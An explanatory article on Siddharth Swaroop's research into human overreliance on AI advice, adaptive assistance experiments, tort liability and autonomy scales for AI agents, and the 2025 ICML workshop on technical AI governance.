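The task limits how far these results apply. All the information needed was on the screen, so medical knowledge or experience could not help. No patient was at risk, and the AI's explanations were easy to check, unlike many real ones. Swaroop and colleagues also suspected that unfamiliar puzzles keep people thinking carefully anyway, which would make AI-after look less useful than it is. These limits matter for law as well as interface design, since Swaroop's later work on liability uses human-computer interaction research to help define reasonable care.

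### Testing personalised advice

A system that adapts to overreliance must first detect it, which is hard outside an experiment because nobody knows which of the AI's answers are wrong. In *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) tried "probe questions", which have known answers and for which the system deliberately recommends a wrong one. In a first experiment with 147 people on the alien task, two probes identified overreliers with 92% accuracy. Easy questions made better probes than hard ones, because almost anyone may accept bad advice on a hard question.

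The 92% may be too high. The probes were meant to predict each person's overreliance rate in the first half of the session, but they appeared in that same half, so they may have counted towards the rate.

The researchers used data from the earlier time-pressure study to choose the best assistance for each situation:

| Person | AI certain, easy question | AI certain, hard question | AI uncertain |
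|---|---|---|---|
| Overrelier | AI-before | AI-before | No AI |
| Not-overrelier | AI-after | AI-before | AI-before |

The time-pressure paper suggested a different arrangement. Overreliers never get AI-after, so the 55% to 70% result has not been tested directly. Instead, the system hides its advice from overreliers when it is uncertain. In the experiment, "uncertain" meant that the recommendation was wrong, so the system hid every wrong recommendation from overreliers but still showed them suboptimal ones. A real model's confidence is a much less reliable guide to its errors.

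The direct test had 526 participants. After two probes lasting about six minutes in total, each person got the personalised policy, a "maladaptive" policy designed for the other group, AI-before on every question, or random assistance. The table shows participants' accuracy relative to the AI's, in percentage points.

| Policy | Overreliers | Not-overreliers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | +3 | +5 | +4 |
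| Maladaptive | −3 | +8 | +3 |
| AI-before only | −3 | +9 | +4 |
| Random | −10 | +9 | 0 |

Overreliers were significantly more accurate under the personalised policy than under each of the other three. Personalisation did not significantly improve accuracy overall (p = 0.11). Not-overreliers were no more accurate with it and took longer, at 51 seconds per question compared with 40 under the maladaptive policy.

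The system may not have needed to classify people at all. Both groups did well with the policy designed for overreliers, which hides wrong advice and was the maladaptive policy for not-overreliers. The table implies that giving it to everyone would have led to an average accuracy 5 to 6 points above the AI's, compared with 4 for the personalised policy, and about 36 seconds per question instead of 42. The difference in accuracy could be noise, and Swaroop and colleagues did not test this comparison. Still, most of the benefit seems to have come from adapting to the AI's errors, and there is little evidence that adapting to the person helped further.

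Swaroop and colleagues explained the disappointing result among not-overreliers differently. In the first experiment, people had ten minutes of random assistance before the policy changed, and not-overreliers apparently learned to check the AI's suggestions. In the second, the change came after about six minutes. Not-overreliers who then got the personalised policy accepted 41% of wrong recommendations, against 18% for those who stayed with random assistance. Some seem to have stopped checking the AI, while others ignored it and took longer. Early experience with an adviser may affect how people use it later, and a policy based on a fixed label for each person would not account for that.

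*Adjust for Trust* (2025), an independent study of adaptive assistance, suggests a stricter way to measure over-reliance. It varied the help according to the user's trust in the AI, on science questions and diagnosis problems. Its simulated sequences had 30 problems, with an AI that was right 71% or 64% of the time, close to the accuracy of Swaroop's. It recorded each user's initial decision and counted over-reliance only when the user switched to a wrong recommendation. This separates being misled by the AI from making the same mistake independently, which Swaroop's AI-before figures cannot do.

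### Accuracy now and skill later

Both alien studies judged advice by the decisions people made while using it. A system could do well on that measure without making its users any better at the task, and could even make them worse. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) treated users' learning as a second goal. Zana Buçinca, then a doctoral student at Harvard, led the study.

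Participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person, given details such as age, health and goals. For each question the system could give no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or help on demand. It chose among these using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from data which actions lead to the highest reward. The reward was

r = (1 − λ)p + λd,

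where p is 1 if the current answer is correct and 0 otherwise, d records whether the person later answers a test question on the same concept correctly without help, and λ sets the weight on learning. "Offline" means that the system learned from existing data, in this case from 142 people who had received randomly assigned kinds of help, and did not experiment on users as it went along.

The system distinguished 64 situations based on the concept being tested, two measures of the person's knowledge, the AI's certainty, and the person's need for cognition, or how much they enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues then tested the learned policies in two experiments, with 316 and 964 new participants. In both, policies trained for accuracy produced significantly more accurate decisions than any of the alternatives, including always giving a recommendation with an explanation. They also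 achieved complementarity, though Harvard's engineering school says only "in many cases."

This is the strongest evidence here that adaptive advice improves accuracy, but it has the same weakness as the personalisation study. The AI's "certainty" was whether its recommendation was correct, which Buçinca and colleagues acknowledged was unrealistic. A policy with that information can withhold help whenever it would mislead.

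Learning was harder to improve. The policy trained for learning beat the one trained for accuracy only among people with low need for cognition, and only in the first experiment. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, a later version of the manuscript, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) attributed this to a lack of good options for the policy to choose from. They knew of only one kind of assistance that had been shown to help people learn, giving an explanation without a recommendation, and only one study had validated it. Help on demand was also limited, because people with low need for cognition seldom asked for it, while those with high need for cognition were more than twice as eager to.

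In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tried to improve on the usual AI explanation. Most AI explanations are "unilateral": they list reasons for the AI's choice. A contrastive explanation compares that choice with the one the person probably had in mind. In one example, a fictional 62-year-old client named Natalie wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI chooses pilates, but many people would choose resistance training, so the system explains that resistance training may build more muscle but pilates does more for flexibility.

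To predict the likely mistake, the researchers fitted the same scoring formula twice, once to an expert's choices and once to those of ordinary people. The two versions weight intensity, goals and preferences differently. The system uses the exercise that scores highest under the ordinary people's weights as the alternative, if it differs from the AI's choice. It then compares the two exercises feature by feature using the expert's weights, and GPT-4 turns the differences into prose.

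The experiment kept 628 participants. Each answered five questions alone, then 14 with one kind of assistance, then five more alone. The AI was right 71.4% of the time, while unaided people in earlier tests had managed about 30%. After adjusting for the first five answers, accuracy on the last five was:

| Assistance during the middle questions | Accuracy afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|
| Contrast with the predicted human choice | 0.47 |
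| Contrast with the person's own first answer | 0.43 |
| Contrast with a random alternative | 0.41 |
| Unilateral explanation | 0.39 |
| No AI | 0.32 |

People learned significantly more from the predicted contrast than from a unilateral explanation (p = 0.02), and it did not reduce their accuracy while using the AI. The gain of 0.08 is less than half a question out of five. The comparison with no AI is less reliable, because the researchers excluded people with near-random accuracy only from the groups that had AI help.

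There is also only weak evidence that anticipating the misconception mattered. The predicted contrast was only marginally better than a random one and did not differ significantly from a contrast with the person's actual answer, though people who answered first felt less competent and less in control. The system used the same model of the average person for everyone, so the study did not test whether tailoring explanations to individuals would teach them more. The final questions came in the same session, so the study could not show whether the learning lasted.

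## Liability for AI agents and the 2025 workshop on technical AI governance

Swaroop writes on the homepage that part of the research aims to "translate AI policies into technical requirements for ML systems". This appears to be the only statement about policy that Swaroop has published alone, and it takes no position on any particular law. Swaroop's policy positions are in co-authored papers, mostly about who should pay when an AI agent causes harm. An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out a series of actions for a user, such as booking a trip or ordering goods, without waiting for instructions at each step.

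### Negligence and foreseeable harm

These papers deal with tort law, which lets an injured person claim compensation even from someone they have no contract with. The usual ground for a claim is negligence. Everyone has a duty of care, meaning they must take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to others. A shopkeeper who mops the floor and puts up no sign is liable if a customer slips, because the fall was foreseeable and a sign would probably have prevented it. Normally the customer has to prove that the shopkeeper was careless. Under strict liability, which mostly applies to unusually dangerous activities, the victim does not have to prove carelessness.

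AI agents make negligence harder to prove. Different companies may have built the model, the software around it and the tools it uses, so the victim may not know whom to sue. The agent's behaviour is also hard to predict, which lets a developer argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

Weiwei Pan, Swaroop and three co-authors addressed the second problem in *Position: AI Agents & Liability*, a paper for workshops at the December 2024 NeurIPS machine learning conference. They asked who is best able to prevent harm and what a reasonable duty of care would be, starting from three properties of AI systems: autonomy, complexity and adaptability. They argued that existing research on these properties already identifies types of foreseeable harm and reasonable actions that developers can take against them. In another version of the paper, Dunlop, Pan and colleagues added that this approach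 avoids having to decide when a system becomes an "agent", a term with no agreed definition.

The argument works because negligence requires people to foresee the type of harm, not the exact event. If studies show that agents often misread vague instructions, a developer can foresee mistakes of that type, even without being able to predict that an agent will delete a particular folder. Asking the user to confirm before deleting anything is then an obvious precaution. Swaroop's experiments on AI advice could also help show that a harm was foreseeable. People short of time accepted more bad recommendations, so a developer who relies on a hurried user to catch an agent's mistakes can foresee that some will get through.

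Research can show that a precaution exists and how well it works, but courts would still have to judge whether leaving it out was unreasonable. That also depends on how burdensome the precaution would be and how serious the harm would be.

### A scale borrowed from self-driving cars

The same five people wrote a second workshop paper, *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (Smakman, Soder and colleagues, 2024), about how responsibility should change as agents become more independent. It proposes an "autonomy scale" for agents, modelled on the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024. *Levels of Autonomy* (Soder, Smakman and colleagues, 2024), a version for another workshop, has the legal scholar Noam Kolt as a sixth author. Both versions describe the analysis as preliminary.

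The fullest account of the scale is *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (Soder, Smakman and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief published in April 2025 by interface, a European think tank, in cooperation with the Ada Lovelace Institute. Soder and Smakman wrote it with Connor Dunlop and Oliver Sussman. They thanked Swaroop, who is not an author, along with Weiwei Pan and Kolt, for "guiding the paper's direction and offering critical input". They revised the table of levels after the workshop version, so the details below are theirs and may differ from what Swaroop signed.

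As the brief explains, British law removes much of the driver's responsibility once a car is driving itself. The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge". If the car speeds or runs a red light, criminal responsibility falls on the "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer. The user-in-charge still has other duties, such as making sure passengers wear seat belts. Under an earlier Act, from 2018, the insurer compensates the victim promptly, then tries to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

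The brief applies the same principle to agents, arguing that more of the liability should move to developers as users lose control. It grades agents from 1 to 5 by how broad their tasks are, whether the user or the system decides when and how to act, and how much of the outside world the agent can reach. It counts everyone who helped build the agent as a developer and suggests holding them jointly responsible, so that the victim doesn't have to work out which one made the mistake.

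However, the brief's summary and main text disagree about where liability starts to move:

| Level | Liability in the summary | Liability in the main text | Strict liability, in the main text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Largely the user's | The user's | Unlikely to be appropriate |
| 3 | Starts moving to developers | The user's | Unlikely to be appropriate |
| 4 | Starts moving to developers | Moves away from the user | Depends on built-in checks |
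| 5 | Developers bear more of it | Moves away from the user | May be appropriate |

The difference at level 3 matters because the brief places agents with explicit control points, such as a user's approval before a payment, at levels 3 and 4. If a user approves a bad plan from a level 3 agent, the main text suggests the user is liable, while the summary suggests both sides are. British car law offers little help here because its main distinction is whether the car can drive itself.

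### A wrong purchase at two levels

Suppose a café uses an AI agent to buy ingredients. Instead of plain flour, the agent orders a flour mix that contains ground almonds, and a customer with a nut allergy becomes seriously ill.

At level 2, the owner tells the agent to reorder flour from the usual supplier, looks at the basket and clicks "buy". The owner decided when to order and from whom, and had a chance to notice the mistake. A court would therefore look mainly at whether the owner checked the order with reasonable care. The developer could still be liable if, for example, the agent displayed the wrong product name.

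At level 5, the owner has only told the agent to keep the kitchen stocked. When flour runs low, the agent finds a cheaper supplier on the open web and pays without showing anybody the order. The owner had no opportunity to stop the purchase, so the developer's liability comes into question. A developer could foresee that an agent free to substitute products would sometimes introduce an allergen. Reasonable precautions might include checking ingredient lists or requiring approval for any new product.

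But the café owner could still be liable at level 5. A court could ask whether it was reasonable to let an agent buy food unsupervised, and whether anybody read the label before baking with the flour. The autonomy level describes who controlled the purchase, but the customer's injury also depended on what happened in the kitchen. If the law copied the British insurance scheme, an insurer would pay the customer before liability was settled, then argue with the café and the developer about their shares.

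The result would be different if nobody had eaten the flour and the café had only lost money. Courts are often reluctant to award compensation for purely financial losses in negligence cases, and the café's contract with the agent's provider would probably determine who paid.

### Careless users, vague levels and existing law

If less control always meant less liability, users would have a reason to choose the most autonomous agent available and stop paying attention. Acknowledging this problem, interface argues that neither users nor developers should escape responsibility completely. Users should remain responsible for deciding to use an agent and for overseeing it where they can, while developers should provide information, safeguards and realistic opportunities for oversight.

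Developers could also exploit the scale by adding an approval button. The button nominally gives the user more control, so it might shift liability to the user even if people click it without reading. The brief presents the incentive to add control points as a benefit of the scale, but the overreliance in Swaroop's timed experiments is a reason for caution. To determine who was really in control, a court would need to know how users behave when the button appears, as well as whether it exists. The brief partly addresses this by recommending that developers add safeguards where human oversight is likely to fail.

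An agent's level may also be hard to determine. The three criteria can indicate different levels for the same agent, such as one that decides for itself when and what to buy but can use only one shop. The same product may also be closely supervised in one office and left alone in another. The brief says that realistic tests of autonomy remain an open research problem, because the result depends on the agent's tools and how people use it as well as on what the model can do.

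A rival scale partly avoids the measurement problem. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, defined five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They treated autonomy as a design decision separate from the agent's capability. A developer can therefore choose a level and build for it, and a court can compare the intended role with what users did. The court would still have to decide whether a user who approves everything counts as an approver or an observer.

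In Britain, the authorities must approve a self-driving car before anyone may use it in self-driving mode, so the user has some official assurance that it is safe. The brief notes that agents have no comparable licensing regime, which further weakens the comparison with cars. It proposes expecting more care from users when they choose an agent and clearer documentation from developers. It also raises the possibility of requiring authorisation for level 5 agents in some high-risk settings. When the brief came out, there was little evidence that the British scheme worked, because no such cars were in use on British roads.

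In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argued that agents mostly resemble traditional products and that tort law needs only targeted refinements, not a special scheme for them. Courts already deal with uncertain causes in medical malpractice cases, where a patient might not have recovered even with proper treatment. Herbosch also suggested treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, a familiar legal category. Herbosch thought that focusing on self-driving cars gives precise but limited insights and draws attention to physical injury, which is only a small part of the harm AI can cause.

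This disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Swaroop and co-authors also worked within existing law, using research to explain what "foreseeable" and "reasonable" should mean for agents. Even the interface brief says tort law already covers AI in principle. The practical question is whether an autonomy scale would help judges apply the ordinary negligence test, or whether they could do just as well by asking directly what each party knew and could have done. The café example suggests they would need to ask those questions anyway.

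*Acting with AI* (2026) moves further away from grading the agent by sorting cases according to how the person and the agent interacted. It separates pure tool use, collaborative planning and "autonomous drift". Ordinary rules on defective products and warnings would cover tool use. For collaborative planning, the paper borrows the test courts use to decide how much control a client had over an independent contractor. Unlike a fixed level for each product, this approach can treat two incidents with the same agent differently.

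The law remained unsettled in mid-2026. In May, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a discussion paper, *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), on how existing law applies to agents and where it may be hard to apply. The paper analyzes a hypothetical case under negligence and then strict liability, and ends with areas for further study.

There has been more progress on evidence. Under any of the competing liability schemes, somebody has to establish what the agent did and on whose instructions. Srinivasan (2026) described technical standards that could help, especially when several agents are involved. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology began an initiative on agent standards, with identity and authentication as a core research priority. The OpenTelemetry project has published common formats for recording an agent's actions, tool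 calls and decisions. The interface brief had also recommended logs and labels of this kind.

### The workshop in Vancouver

Standards for recording what agents do are an example of technical AI governance, the technical analysis and tools that support AI governance. On 19 July 2025, Swaroop was one of eight organisers of a workshop on the subject at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Vancouver. ICML's *Workshop on Technical AI Governance* (2025) lists the others as Ben Bucknall, Lisa Soder, Carlos Mougan, Fazl Barez, Anka Reuel, Michael Osborne and Robert Trager.

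Three of them had set out the problem a year earlier in *Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024). The paper surveyed policy documents from the EU, the US and China and found significant gaps between what governments wanted and what existing tools could do. Before the workshop, Soder argued in *Technical Infrastructure for AI oversight* that policies exist, but regulators and companies often lack the means to monitor what models can do, find problematic training data or shut down dangerous activity.

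The organisers warned in ICML's programme that this gap can make policies ineffective or even harmful. They also complained that the field had too few places to exchange research. They promised that both technical and policy specialists would review every submission, to bring the two professions together.

*Attestable Audits*, an accepted paper by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, proposes a missing tool for outside audits of AI models. If a regulator requires such an audit, the company may not want to hand over the model, and the auditor may not want to hand over the test questions, because the company could train on them. The paper proposes running the test inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that hides its contents even from the machine's operator. The hardware certifies which program ran, and users can check that they are dealing with the model that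 passed. Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype and ran typical audit benchmarks on Meta's language model Llama-3.1. The method would stop a company from faking a result, but it can't improve a poor safety test.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) considered a much more drastic policy. It outlined the technical measures governments would need for a coordinated halt to dangerous AI development and deployment. The paper came from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. The team called its ideas preliminary. The workshop also included work by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues on trends in AI supercomputers, and a proposal by Shayne Longpre and colleagues for how outsiders should report flaws in AI systems.

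The organisers also invited people who might use such tools. ICML's *Extended Lunch Break / Poster Session / Office Hours* (2025) lists a session with the UK AI Security Institute, the EU AI Office and "CAISI", which could mean either the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation or the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Soder's notice listed both as participants.

Soder and Bucknall gave the opening and closing remarks. Swaroop does not appear to have published any statement about the workshop, and the homepage's news list does not mention it. Helping to organise the workshop suggests that Swaroop shared its general aim of connecting technical research with policy. It is not evidence that Swaroop supported any particular paper or held a view on halting AI development, because organisers can accept work for discussion without agreeing with it.

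A second edition took place in Seoul on 10 July 2026. The conference programme lists only Soder and Wei as organisers of the *Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research*, so Swaroop apparently did not organise it again. The subjects still ranged widely. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes six papers by its own team, including one on how governments might lose the option to govern AI by waiting too long, and another on whether training models across many locations would undermine controls on computing power.

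### Measuring bias and designing companions

Swaroop has worked on another case where a policy goal depends on a technical measurement. Enforcing a rule against biased language models requires a test for bias, often called a probe. One probe might involve asking a model directly whether men make better engineers. Another might involve having it write references for a man and a woman with identical qualifications, then comparing the references. A model could pass the first probe and fail the second, so a regulator would have to decide which result matters for how people will use the model.

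Swaroop, Kirsten Morehouse and Weiwei Pan took up this problem in "Rethinking LLM Bias Probing Using Lessons from the Social Sciences", which ML Anthology lists as a 2025 ICML position paper. Social scientists have long faced a similar problem, because people's questionnaire answers may not match their behaviour. Swaroop had earlier co-written a workshop paper whose title states its recommendation, "Understanding Model Bias Requires Systematic Probing Across Tasks". In the reference-letter example, that would mean testing the model on both tasks before drawing a conclusion.

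A paper by Swaroop, listed for September 2025 on the bibliography page *Siddharth Swaroop*, calls measuring and mitigating overreliance "necessary for building human-compatible AI". Swaroop also wrote "AI Companions Are Not the Solution to Loneliness: Design Choices and Their Drawbacks" with Jonas Raedler and Weiwei Pan for a 2025 workshop. AI companions are chatbots made to act as friends or partners. The subtitle's focus on design fits the approach of the liability papers. If a companion harms its users because of its design, the developer may have been able to foresee the harm and choose a different design.
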